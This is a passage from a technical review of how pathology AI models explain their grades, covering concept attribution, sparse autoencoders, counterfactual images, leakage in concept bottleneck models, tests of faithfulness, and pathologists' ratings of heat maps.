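With $R^2=0.6$, a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 0.4, $Br$ is 0.3. All six scores were then divided by the largest absolute score, so the most influential measurement always gets 1 or −1. Texture correlation, roughly how predictable a pixel's brightness is from its neighbours, scored −1, meaning that higher values pushed the model towards "no tumour". Texture contrast scored 0.25. Nuclear area also had a reliable effect, while two shape measures scored close to zero.

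Graziani and colleagues point out that the texture result fits the Nottingham system, in which unusually dark nuclei are a sign of abnormality. But the model detected tumour and did not grade it, and a pathologist can judge the size of nuclei much more easily than their texture correlation. The study is mainly of historical interest as an early attempt to connect a pathology model to the measurements behind a grading criterion.

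### Writing a slide as a sum of named concepts

Both kinds of vector need example images or measurements for every finding. A vision-language model can be used without them because it places images and phrases in the same embedding space. Software can use the embedding of the phrase "cribriform glands" as the direction for that finding.

In September 2026, a team led by Microsoft Research described a method of this kind, called SCOPE, in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026). They took their vocabulary from the captions of Quilt-1M, a set of about a million image-caption pairs drawn from educational pathology videos. A language model filtered out diagnoses such as "carcinoma", which would give away the answer, and kept visible features such as "signet ring cell". The final list has 989 concepts.

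A vision-language model called PathGen-CLIP-L turns each tile of a slide into an embedding. The software adds these up, with weights, into a slide embedding $z$, and a linear classifier computes the log-odds of a class from it as $\ell=z\cdot w+b$. SCOPE then looks for a short list of concepts that together reproduce the slide embedding. It chooses amounts $u_k\ge 0$ that minimise

$$\Big\|\sum_k u_k c_k-\tilde z\Big\|^2+2\lambda\sum_k u_k$$

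where $c_k$ is the embedding of concept $k$ and $\tilde z$ is the slide embedding after an adjustment that makes images and phrases comparable. The second term penalises every amount above zero, so most of the 989 stay at zero and about 25 remain. Because the classifier is linear, its output splits into one contribution per concept:

$$\ell=\sum_k u_k\,(c_k\cdot w)+\rho+b$$

The residual $\rho$ is the contribution of everything in $z$ that the concepts fail to reproduce. Here is an invented slide from a classifier that distinguishes oligodendroglioma from astrocytoma, two brain tumours:

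| Concept | Amount $u_k$ | Classifier's weight $c_k\cdot w$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cytoplasm | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Microcalcification | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Elongated nuclei | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 |

The concepts contribute 1.0 in total. If $\rho$ is 0.2 and $b$ is −0.2, the log-odds of oligodendroglioma are 1.0, which is a probability of 73%. If $\rho$ were −1.5 instead, the log-odds would be −0.7 and the classifier would choose astrocytoma, although the table would be the same. A display of the concepts therefore needs to include the residual $\rho$.

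### How often the names are right

SCOPE describes a whole class by averaging these contributions over all slides and having a language model turn the result into one to three sentences. Lazard and colleagues built a benchmark for such descriptions, MorphoRecoveryBench, from seven tasks in six organs. Another language model splits each description into claims and compares them with a pathologist-approved reference text. Precision $P$ is the share of claims that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of expected features that the description mentions. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. If two of a description's four claims are correct and it mentions two of five expected features, its F1 is 0.44.

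| How the method assigns concepts | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.09 |
| By similarity between each tile and all 989 concepts (dense) | 0.11 |
| By similarity, keeping the top 25 per tile | 0.31 |
| As a sparse sum for each tile | 0.47 |
| As a sparse sum for the whole slide (SCOPE) | 0.50 |

Dense similarity was statistically no better than choosing concepts at random. It compares the image with each concept separately, and many concepts have similar embeddings. Suppose that "clear cytoplasm" and a wrong but related term have embeddings with a similarity of 0.8, and that an image matches "clear cytoplasm" exactly. Dense similarity gives "clear cytoplasm" a score of 1.0 and the wrong term 0.8. The wrong term's score rises and falls with the right one's from image to image, so the classifier can get nearly the same information from either and may rely on the wrong term.

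In a sparse sum, once "clear cytoplasm" has accounted for the image, adding a related term would only increase the penalty, so that term's amount stays at zero. Keeping the 25 most similar concepts removes much of the clutter, but several of the 25 may be variants of one finding. The sparse sum produces a more varied list, which is why most of its further gain is in recall.

This result applies to very long vocabularies. Earlier pathology studies used dense similarity with only a few tens of concepts chosen for the task, which makes confusion between concepts less likely, and Gleason grading needs only about nine. Lazard and colleagues also found that the sparse method scored individual concepts less accurately than dense similarity on representative patches. Dense similarity may therefore be the better choice for checking whether a particular patch contains cribriform glands.

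An F1 of 0.50 means the descriptions still contain many wrong claims and omissions. Some name features that don't belong in the organ. PathGen-CLIP-L, for example, gives almost the same embedding to "clear nucleus" and "corp rond", an abnormal cell found in skin. The scoring is also lenient, because the judge is told to accept paraphrases and clinically associated features. Still, its F1 scores correlated well with a pathologist's on 47 descriptions (0.87).

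High accuracy did not guarantee correct concept names. The classifier behind SCOPE had an average AUC of 0.95, and 0.93 without the residual. The concept amounts thus contain nearly all the information the classifier needs, even where their names are wrong. With two other vision-language models in place of PathGen-CLIP-L, the average AUC stayed above 0.86 but F1 fell to 0.27 and 0.22.

SCOPE bears indirectly on a single patient's grade. The benchmark tests descriptions of classes of slides and doesn't measure how often the concept list for an individual slide is right. Of the seven tasks, five are about tumour type, such as lobular versus ductal breast cancer, two are about molecular features, and none is about grade. The slide embedding also doesn't record how findings are arranged across the slide, so SCOPE could not show a pathologist which glands to look at or how much of the tumour they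 cover.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns its own set of features by representing each embedding as a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero for any one image, and reconstructing the embedding from that list. A feature often responds to one recurring appearance, but it has no name until someone inspects the images that activate it or compares it with expert labels.

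The model by Zafeiriou and colleagues, which uses the GleasonXAI annotations, has 2,048 such features. About 48 are active for a typical square of tissue 32 micrometres across. The researchers adjusted the autoencoder to the annotations and could then name 69 features after six findings. A separate network uses all 2,048 features to assign the Gleason patterns.

To see how much the grading network depends on the named features, the researchers set the features for one pattern to zero and counted the areas the network still assigned to that pattern. Across 506 test slides, the number of pattern 3 areas fell by 98%, pattern 5 areas by 90% and pattern 4 areas by 49%. For comparison, they removed random sets of unnamed features of equal size and activity on 100 of the slides. The resulting changes in area counts ranged from a 15% fall to a 31% rise.

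This is good evidence that the network relies on the named features for patterns 3 and 5. But about half of the pattern 4 areas survived, so much of the evidence for that pattern, which matters most in treatment decisions, is still unnamed. Zafeiriou and colleagues suggest that part of it comes from glomeruloid glands, for which they had too few annotations.

The feature names are uncertain for pattern 5. Removing the five features named for comedonecrosis (dead cells) eliminated 65% of pattern 5 areas, but only one of the five responded more strongly to comedonecrosis than to any other finding. Most of the five are also in the set for cords, because comedonecrosis and cords often occur together in the annotations. The 65% reduction therefore doesn't show that the network was responding to dead cells.

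The method also doesn't explain a grading model that a hospital already owns, because the researchers trained their grading network on the features from the start. Using the features reduced accuracy only a little. In a matched comparison on biopsies, the Macro Dice for tissue areas was 0.728 with the features and 0.742 with the original embeddings, but the features gave slightly better agreement on the Grade Group.

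### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows what the tissue would have to look like for the model to give a different answer. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) generates such images for whole slides. It uses a sparse autoencoder to obtain a concept typical of the target class, then shifts the embeddings of the tiles that most influence the classifier's output towards that concept. An image generator draws new tiles from the shifted embeddings and blends them into the slide. The same classifier then scores the edited slide.

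For prostate cancer, changing about 1% of the tissue tiles from pattern 4 towards pattern 5 raised the classifier's probability for pattern 5 above 0.9. Changes from the lower patterns to pattern 4 or 5 took more editing. The classifier's sensitivity to pattern 5 is broadly consistent with the biopsy rule, under which a small amount of that pattern can decide the score.

Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases of prostate, colorectal and head-and-neck tissue, with two pathologists assessing each case. They did not know which method had produced which image. In 55 of the 60 assessments, they rated SCALE's image as more plausible than the images from two simpler methods. In 58 of the 60, they found that the edited image matched the target class better than the original did.

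The review shows that the edits look like the intended change, but not that they changed nothing else. If the generator also darkens the stain slightly, the classifier may be responding to that. The pathologists also compared the images with those from weaker generators, not with real tissue of the target class. As Lazard and colleagues point out, a pair of images comes without a named finding, so the pathologist still has to work out what differs.

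### Can a model simply write its reasons?

Many vision-language models can also write, so a hospital could ask one for a grade and a paragraph of reasons. Patel and colleagues think such models could eventually offer diagnostic suggestions with clear rationales, and they cite Gleason grading by CONCH, a pathology model, as a promising sign. But the text may describe the image without showing what the grade was based on. Studies that test this for Gleason grades are hard to find, but research on other grading tasks and on medical images in general provides fairly clear evidence.

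In some systems, the text cannot have influenced the grade because another model assigned the grade first. *From Pixels to Explanations* (2026) describes a system for diabetic retinopathy in which a classifier grades a retinal photograph. A vision-language model then receives the photograph, the grade and the probability of each grade, and writes a rationale. If the classifier is wrong, the vision-language model is given the wrong grade. However, it is prompted to use cautious wording and state uncertainty explicitly, and the system adds a Grad-CAM heat map because the text alone doesn't point to anything in the image.

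*Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) connects the text more closely to the prediction. Its language model receives the cancer prediction, the concepts an earlier stage predicted (with their confidence values), and the relevant passage of BI-RADS, the standard guideline for reporting breast imaging. The text can therefore describe what the earlier stage computed, but it can't be more faithful than those concepts are.

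Some models are trained on rationales written to fit a known answer. For *See, Measure, and Reason* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol wrote training texts about pathology images. Its prompt included the correct answer and the instruction "Your job is NOT to decide the answer". For images with annotated cells, the prompt also included the true cell counts, so at least the numbers in those texts should be right. A model trained on such examples learns what a good justification looks like, but the examples don't record how anyone reached the answer.

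Other models write their reasoning before the answer, so the text could in principle shape the answer. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) checked whether each step of such reasoning matched the image, and found that this was only weakly related to whether the final answer was right. *Multimodal Survival Analysis with Locally Deployable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a survival model whose text about one patient with stomach cancer was sensible and based on the pathology report, which listed cancer in all 11 lymph nodes examined. The model still overestimated the patient's chance of surviving three years.

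Sometimes the text doesn't depend on the image at all. *CheXthought* (2026) asked several models to interpret a chest X-ray without supplying one, and every model reported disease findings every time. The wording of the request may have encouraged this, but a second experiment used real X-rays with the relevant region covered. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, then never reported an enlarged heart but still reported fluid around the lungs in 75% of cases. In pathology, *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) found that many models answered a substantial share of test questions correctly without the slide.

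The usual ways of scoring rationales can miss these failures. The evaluation in *PathReasoner-R1* rates a model's reasoning from 1 to 5 by how closely it matches an expert's written reasoning, which measures plausibility. Automatic comparisons of wording are weaker still. In an example from *PathGLS* (2026), a common measure of text similarity gave a score of 0.74 to a description of skin whose outer layer had become "a shimmering, crystalline shield of violet glass".

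Using a second model as a checker also has limits. *Med-StepBench* (2026) tested whether models could detect false statements about medical images. Without a rationale, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 88% of the false statements, but about half of the statements it flagged were true. When the statements came with a clinician's rationale, it caught only 70%. Rationales written by a language model did not lower Gemini's detection rate, but they cut Med-Flamingo's from 84% to 24%.

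The objection therefore holds for most written rationales. A pathologist can still check the findings in a rationale, but only if it gives their locations in the image.

*SlideBank* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stores written findings together with their locations. The software explores a slide once and picks out informative regions and patches. A vision-language model describes each patch, and the software translates the descriptions into standard entries such as "marked nuclear pleomorphism", "high mitotic activity" and "low tubule formation", which correspond to the three parts of the Nottingham grade. Each entry records whether the finding is present, absent or unknown, along with a confidence level and the patches that support it.

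When someone asks about the grade, the software looks up the relevant entries and retrieves their images. A vision-language model answers the question separately for the whole slide, the regions and the patches, and the software combines the answers with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Suppose the model gives grade 3 a probability of 0.3 for the whole slide, and chooses grade 3 for 60% of the regions and 80% of the patches. Grade 3's total is $0.2\times0.3+0.4\times0.6+0.4\times0.8=0.62$, so the answer is grade 3.

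A pathologist can trace this answer to particular patches and look at them. However, the entries mainly determine which images the model receives. How the model turns an image and its description into a vote remains hidden, so correcting a wrong entry would change the grade only if the software then retrieved different images. The system is also not yet accurate enough for grading. It answered 53% and 51% of the questions correctly on two whole-slide benchmarks, although it gave the same answer to reworded questions more than 99% of the time.

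A more direct test is to alter the written findings and see whether the answer changes. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) warns that a change may not show that the model relied on those findings, because medical vision-language models tend to defer to whatever text they receive. A model might abandon its grade because someone inserted a contrary sentence, even if its own reasoning played no part in the original answer.

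## How can one tell whether the named finding drove the grade?

A model that writes out its reasons may have graded the image in some other way, and a model that computes its grade from findings can still give a misleading reason. For "cribriform glands" to have driven a grade of pattern 4, the model must have detected the finding from the glands themselves and then used it to compute the grade, and either step can fail on its own.

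A concept bottleneck model guarantees the link from finding to grade. If a program adds Nottingham scores of 3, 2 and 3 and displays grade 3, the scores produced the grade. GleasonXAI derives its patterns from its findings in the same way. But the link from image to finding is as opaque as in any other image model. The network that scores mitoses may have learned to detect dividing cells, or only the dark specks that usually accompany them in the training slides.

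High accuracy on the findings doesn't show that the named finding drove the grade. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used heat maps to show that a network can predict a concept accurately without relying only on the features that define it, as Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) recounts in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. This is more likely when findings occur together. If nearly every training patch with comedonecrosis also contains solid sheets of tumour, a network can predict comedonecrosis accurately by detecting the sheets.

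### How a concept value can carry more than its name

Most concept bottleneck models pass probabilities to the grading step rather than a yes or no. Suppose two patches both contain cribriform glands, and the model gives them values of 0.55 and 0.95 for that concept. With a cut-off of 0.5, both count as "cribriform present". But the second patch also has dead cells inside the glands (necrosis), which makes it pattern 5, and the model has no concept for necrosis.

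If the developer trains both parts of the model together, the model can reduce its grading error by giving the finding "cribriform glands" a value near 0.95 when the glands contain dead cells and near 0.55 when they don't. The grading step then assigns pattern 4 to values between 0.5 and 0.75, and pattern 5 to higher values. Both grades are right, but a pathologist sees the same finding for both patches and cannot tell why the grades differ. If the pathologist confirms the finding in the patch without dead cells by setting its value to 1, the grade wrongly changes to pattern 5.

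The extra information is leakage. In this example it is medically relevant, but the same gap between 0.55 and 0.95 could carry the colour of the stain. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the label $y$ that the exact value $\hat c$ adds to the yes-or-no value $c$:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

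Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If half of all cribriform patches are pattern 4 and half are pattern 5, knowing only that cribriform glands are present leaves one bit of uncertainty about the pattern, the same as a coin toss. Knowing the exact value removes that uncertainty, so one bit leaks for these patches.

### Studies that found leakage

Leakage can occur even if the part of the model that predicts findings is trained without grades. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on images of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's probabilities for the two concepts. Since both concepts were always absent, it should have been right 50% of the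 time, but it reached 69%. The probabilities still varied with the shape of the digit, and the second network learned to use that variation.

Ordinary accuracy figures can miss leakage completely. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared two models on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. Both models got every concept and label right. When the researchers replaced the predicted probabilities with the true yes-or-no values, the first model's accuracy stayed at 100% while the second's fell to about 33%. The second model had learned to read the labels from the exact probabilities, much like the grading step that separates 0.55 from 0.95.

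The model that failed was trained with less weight on the concepts. Parisini and colleagues also found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed some of the concepts a task needed. Leakage also increased in seven of nine comparisons when the grading step was too simple for the true rule, because the concept values then had to encode what the step could not compute. A developer who chooses a plain weighted sum so that clinicians can read it may therefore make the concept values less trustworthy.

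*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four types of concept model, defined as how much more information a predicted concept carried about the label than its true value did. On a scale where 0 means no leakage, a standard bottleneck scored 0.05, and two types with richer concept representations scored 0.10 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to predict the label.

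### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before grading. With these "hard" concepts, the grading step receives identical values for the two cribriform patches and gives them the same grade, so one of the grades is wrong. Accuracy can drop considerably when the list of findings is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues tested this on photographs of skin lesions annotated with 18 findings. A grading step that received the true values of all 18 separated benign from malignant lesions with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 84% after the researchers removed some of the findings.

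Rounding also hides the model's uncertainty, since the model passes on a 1 whether it is barely sure of a finding or certain. It doesn't fully solve the problem, either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together carry a surprising amount of information about an image.

With independent training, the grading step is trained only on the experts' own findings, so it cannot learn what a difference between 0.55 and 0.95 reveals. This reduced accuracy only slightly on the knee X-rays, but far more when Espinosa Zarlenga trained models to identify 200 bird species from only 22 attributes. The independently trained model was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a model with a side channel.

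A side channel is a set of unnamed values, 500 in this case, that the grading step receives along with the concepts. These values can carry information that the concepts leave out and that might otherwise end up in the named values, but they don't do so reliably. When Mahinpei and colleagues replaced one of three concepts with an unnamed value, that value did not consistently represent the missing concept, and the named values still carried information about it.

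Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such leakage can be "benign", because concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage would often be too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes penalising the model during training for errors it makes after all its named concepts have been corrected. With this penalty, the side-channel model used the named concepts much as the independent model did. On average, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each bird species were the same in both models. The overlap was 4.5 between two independent models trained from different starting points, and 2.0 between the independent model and a side-channel model trained without the penalty.

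That is good evidence that a side channel need not displace the named concepts. But the argument is weaker for Gleason grading than for birds, because the criteria are supposed to determine the pattern. If unnamed values change a Gleason grade, the software should display their contribution, as with the residual in SCOPE.

### Correcting a finding

The easiest test is to change a finding and see whether the grade changes. For example, a model might score a breast tumour 3 for tubules, 2 for nuclei and 3 for mitoses, a total of 8, which is grade 3. If a pathologist decides that most of the marked "mitoses" are dying cells and changes the mitotic score to 1, the total falls to 6 and the grade should drop to 2.

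If the grade stays at 3, the displayed scores did not determine it under the Nottingham rule, and the pathologist should not treat them as the reason for it.

The test needs a correction that should change the grade. Raising the nuclear score from 2 to 3 would bring the total to 9, which is still grade 3, so an unchanged grade would not show whether the system used the nuclear score. If the grading step is a learned function, its predicted probability is more informative than the displayed grade. If correcting the mitotic score lowers the probability of grade 3 from 0.95 to 0.60, that score has influence even though the displayed grade is the same.

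If the grade drops to 2, the model uses its mitotic score, but that score may come from the wrong features. A network that responded to dark specks would give the same total of 8 and the same drop to 6.

Parisini and colleagues conclude that a model whose accuracy falls after corrections certainly leaks, but that a model that improves may leak too. The second point applies especially to models that store one set of numbers for "finding present" and another for "finding absent", as the brain tumour model of Wang and colleagues does. If training includes simulated corrections, the model can put extra information about the label into whichever set the correct answer would select. The correction then improves the prediction partly because of the leaked information. Parisini and colleagues detected this effect in bird photographs but not in skin lesions.

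*TRACE* (2026), which uses MRI to assess how brain tumours respond to treatment, calculates some of its concepts from others by fixed rules. Correcting one concept therefore updates everything derived from it, which makes the effect of the correction easier to follow. However, the paper acknowledges that the learned concepts may still carry extra information to the final prediction.

### When a right correction makes the grade worse

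A busy pathologist will correct one or two findings and leave the rest. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested what happens partway through a series of corrections. They used side-channel models with 50 bird attributes, trained with the penalty that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 attributes reduced the average error. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than before any correction.

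A model can learn to rely on particular combinations of concept values and unnamed values, including their mistakes. Correcting one value creates a combination that the grading step rarely or never received in training. When Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for each individual correction that increased the error, the share of correction orders that were harmful at some point fell to 51.4%.

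These percentages overstate the harm, because a point counted as harmful if the error rose by more than a hundred-millionth of a unit. The largest rise averaged only 0.0054 units before the new penalty and 0.0004 after it. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

Corrections can also do less harm because the model responds less to them. Suppose corrections increase a model's error by a total of 10 in some images and reduce it by 40 in others, for a net improvement of 30. In a model that responds half as strongly, they increase error by 5 and reduce it by 20, which halves the harm but also cuts the net improvement to 15.

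*When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in breast ultrasound. Radiologists describe a lump by features such as its margin and orientation, and the models used six such descriptors to predict whether it was malignant. The study compared a model trained to do well on average after corrections with one trained for the worst case, both starting from the same uncorrected predictions. In all 21 comparisons, worst-case training reduced the harm but reduced the benefit by more, so the corrected predictions were worse. Developers who report a correction test should therefore give the error before and after correction, along with the harm.

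### Removing the tissue

Correcting a concept value does not change the image, so testing the link from image to finding requires changing the tissue shown in it. A developer can cover the glands that the model outlined as cribriform and run the model again. If the predicted probability of cribriform glands stays the same, the model did not need the outlined glands for that prediction. Other cribriform glands in the patch could explain the result, so the developer has to cover those as well.

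Researchers use an automated version of this test to compare heat maps. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (da Silva, 2026) applied several methods to three networks that detect breast cancer in small patches of lymph node. Among them, Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM by weighting each place in a feature map separately. SHAP estimates each pixel's average contribution to the output, relative to a set of reference images. LIME hides random pieces of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output.

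Plausibility was measured as agreement with experts, using intersection over union (IoU). This is the area that the heat map and the pathologists' annotation share, divided by the area that either covers. If the annotation has 100 pixels, the heat map has 80 and they share 60, the IoU is $60/120=0.5$.

For faithfulness, da Silva replaced the most important pixels with the image's average colour in 100 steps and recorded how far the probability $f$ of cancer fell. The average fall is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

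$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[f(x)-f(x_k)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x_k$ is the image after step $k$, and $K$ is the number of steps. For example, if $K=3$ and the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.3 and then 0.1, the AOPC is $(0.3+0.6+0.8)/3=0.57$. The IoU values below are for the most accurate network, and the AOPC values are averages over all three networks.

| Method | IoU with annotations | AOPC |
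|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, average of three versions | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME, square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Grad-CAM++ agreed best with the annotations, but SHAP was the most faithful to the model. A developer who chose a method by showing heat maps to pathologists could therefore pick a less faithful one. Grad-CAM++'s lead over SHAP in agreement with the annotations is uncertain. The confidence intervals for the two IoU values don't overlap, but a direct test found no significant difference ($p=0.12$), and these results are hard to reconcile.

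The study has little bearing on grading. The task was to detect cancer, all images came from one benchmark of images from two Dutch hospitals, and none of the methods outputs a named finding. The IoU values also cover only patches that the network classified correctly, although a pathologist most needs a good explanation when the model is wrong.

### Why blanking out tissue can mislead

Innani and colleagues warn that covering part of a slide with a solid colour creates artefacts that distort the result. A grey square doesn't occur in stained tissue, so the probability may fall because the image no longer resembles anything the model was trained on, rather than because the evidence is hidden. The test in da Silva's study has the same problem, since it filled in pixels with an average colour. The test may also favour some methods over others, because removing scattered pixels leaves a different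 artefact from removing a whole region.

A control helps to separate the effect of hiding the glands from the effect of the grey patch that covers them. Suppose covering the cribriform glands lowers the probability of pattern 4 from 0.9 to 0.4, and covering an equally large area of connective tissue lowers it to 0.6. The patch itself then accounts for roughly 0.3 of the 0.5 fall, and hiding the glands accounts for the other 0.2.

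In *HiGATE*, Dad, He and Shen (2026) avoided blank areas by using a model that represents tissue as a network of cells, each described by its appearance and shape. Shuffling the features of the most influential 10% of cells reduced accuracy by 61.3%, compared with 18.7% for randomly chosen cells. The difference is strong evidence that the model relied on the cells its explanation highlighted. But the drop for random cells shows that disturbing the data lowers accuracy by itself, even when the shuffled values come from real cells.

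For ordinary images, a developer can replace tissue with other tissue. An image generator such as the one in SCALE can redraw a tile, or the developer can copy material from elsewhere on the same slide so that the stain matches. In the breast cancer example, the developer could replace each marked mitosis with a neighbouring tumour cell that is not dividing. The mitotic score should then fall from 3 to 1 and the grade from 3 to 2. If the score doesn't fall, the marked cells were not its source. As a control, the developer can swap non-dividing tumour cells for one another, which should change neither the score nor the grade.

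### Randomising the model

An explanation that reflects what a model learned should change when its trained weights are replaced with random numbers. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing this by randomizing a network's weights layer by layer and comparing the heat maps before and after. Some popular methods kept producing nearly the same maps, which mostly traced the edges in the picture. Grad-CAM passed, but passing shows only that the map depends on the trained weights, which may encode a shortcut.

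For a concept model, a developer can instead shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does. Random patches of prostate tissue would then have the label "cribriform", so the model could no longer learn to recognise that pattern from the labels. If it still grades well, its "cribriform" value must be carrying information about the grade in some other way.

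The paper reports that this test and a companion test with true concept values showed no sign of leakage in its own model. A model that gets its concepts from a vision-language model, without expert labels, leaked strongly because its final step inferred the class from the exact concept values. A hospital cannot run the shuffling test on software it has bought, because the test requires retraining the model.

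### Changing the scanner or the stain

Scanning the same glass slide on two scanners changes the colours and sharpness of the image but not the tissue, so the findings and the grade should stay the same. Innani and colleagues note that gradient-based heat maps are sensitive to both the scanner and the stain, but they give no figures for how much explanations shift. Da Silva left the effect of staining differences open.

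How the output changes between the two scans can help locate a fault. If "cribriform glands" disappears from the list on the second scan and the grade changes with it, the link from image to finding depends on colour or sharpness. If the finding stays on the list but its value rises from 0.55 to 0.95 and the grade moves from pattern 4 to pattern 5, the grading step is using information in the value beyond whether cribriform glands are present. If nothing changes, the model could still depend on a cue that both scans share, such as a pen mark on the glass.

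## What do pathologists say about the explanations?

Many studies of explanations in pathology skip such tests and ask pathologists for their opinion instead. How much the answers reveal depends on the question. Rating a heat map from 1 to 5 shows whether the pathologist likes it. Comparing the findings the pathologist names as important with the model's shows whether the explanation is plausible. To find out whether an explanation has taught the pathologist anything about the model, researchers have to ask for a prediction, such as what grade the model will give the next slide.

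Ratings are the easiest of these to collect, and most of the evidence consists of them.

### Five heat maps in Augsburg

The most relevant study for Gleason grading, published by Manz and colleagues in March 2025, took place at the University Hospital of Augsburg between April and June 2023. All 15 pathologists in the hospital's department took part. Nine had worked in pathology for five years or less, and about half had no experience with AI in the field.

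The study compared five ways of making heat maps. Grad-CAM and its refinement Grad-CAM++ highlight broad regions. Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and saliency maps (here the name of a specific method) work at the level of pixels, and their maps look more like scattered dots or fine edges.

The screen showed four linked views of each slide. One was plain, and one coloured every tile by its predicted Gleason pattern. The third had a "general" heat map, which averaged the model's attention over all the classes. The fourth had a "class-based" heat map, which showed the regions that would count towards one class. A pathologist who doubted a grade of pattern 4 could use the class-based map to see which regions counted towards pattern 3, as long as the model gave pattern 3 a probability of at least 0.3 there.

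The researchers prepared 10 slides from 10 different cases, and the pathologists evaluated as many as they could in a session of 60 to 90 minutes. Each completed between one and five evaluations, 44 in all. For every slide they rated the five methods on a scale from 1 to 5, ranked them, and answered general questions about the AI. Grad-CAM++ did best:

| Question | Grad-CAM++ | Methods that scored significantly lower |
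|---|---|---|
| Do the marked areas correspond to the regions of interest? | 3.95 | saliency maps (3.30) |
| Does the method mark those areas precisely? | 3.52 | guided backpropagation (2.86), integrated gradients (2.89), saliency maps (2.91) |
| Is the explanation transparent and understandable? | 3.89 | guided backpropagation (3.14), saliency maps (3.25) |

Grad-CAM++ came first in 29 of the 44 rankings, and Grad-CAM came second in 23. The study reports no significant difference between the two on any question, so these pathologists' preference for broad regions over fine detail is the clearer result.

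On the general questions, pathologists agreed in 29 of 44 answers that the explanations were helpful, in 27 that they improved trustworthiness, and in 36 that they made the AI easier to understand. Manz and colleagues conclude that explanations can improve the usefulness and acceptance of AI, though they call their study a pilot and ask for larger ones.

These figures count answers rather than pathologists. Nobody completed more than five evaluations, so the 27 answers about trustworthiness came from at least six pathologists, but possibly not many more. Pathologists also had no session using the AI without heat maps, so "improved" is their own judgment of how the heat maps affected their trust, rather than a measured change.

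### Accurate slides and an inverted map

Manz and colleagues chose the 10 slides because the AI's Gleason grading was generally accurate on them. This doesn't make the 27 answers wrong, since it is reasonable to trust a model that grades correctly. But a good explanation should also lower trust when the model makes a mistake, and these slides gave few chances to test that. A method that made every grade look convincing, right or wrong, could have received the same answers. Manz and colleagues leave to future research whether heat maps help pathologists notice misclassifications.

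A software fault also inverted Grad-CAM's general heat map, so it highlighted the regions that had least influenced the model's output. Grad-CAM still came second of the five methods.

Grad-CAM's second place may be due largely to its class-based map, in which the researchers report no fault. The pathologists saw this map alongside the general one and preferred it in 33 of the 44 evaluations. The study therefore doesn't show that pathologists cannot tell a correct heat map from a reversed one.

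A comparison with Grad-CAM++, whose general map was not inverted, is more informative. The pathologists preferred its class-based version in 31 of 44 evaluations. If they had recognised the inverted Grad-CAM map as wrong, they should have rejected it much more often than the general Grad-CAM++ map, but the difference was only two evaluations. Up to 11 answers favoured a map that showed the opposite of what it should have. With so few participants this is only suggestive, but it fits the general weakness of ratings, which measure plausibility and not faithfulness.

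The supervisors also noticed confusion that the ratings did not capture. Participants had trouble distinguishing the AI's grade from the explanation of that grade. The general heat map used red for the most influential areas, but the pathologists were used to red as a sign of malignancy, and red also marked pattern 5 on the same screen. They could therefore mistake a region that had strongly influenced the model for high-grade cancer. In most answers, participants still agreed that the explanations made the AI easier to understand.

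### Other formats

The Augsburg study compared heat maps only with each other, so it doesn't show whether pathologists would rather have named findings. An earlier study, *The Explainability Paradox* (Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues, 2022), offered both kinds of explanation. It describes itself as the first mixed-methods study of how users interact with AI explanations in digital pathology. The model in its questionnaire measured Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. Pathologists stain for it and report the percentage of tumour nuclei that take up the stain.

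The description of the survey's code on Ecosyste.ms' *xai-in-digital-pathology* lists seven example explanations:

- two heat maps, one for a single marked object and one for a whole region
- a concept attribution, which shows the features that counted most towards a positive result
- prototypes, meaning typical positive and negative examples from the region
- two sets of counterfactual images, which change step by step from negative to positive
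- trust scores, which pick out low-confidence results for review

For each example, participants answered four questions about whether it was intelligible, informative and valuable to them. According to Manz and colleagues, and to the developers of xPath, participants preferred simple visual explanations because these resemble how pathologists examine a slide.

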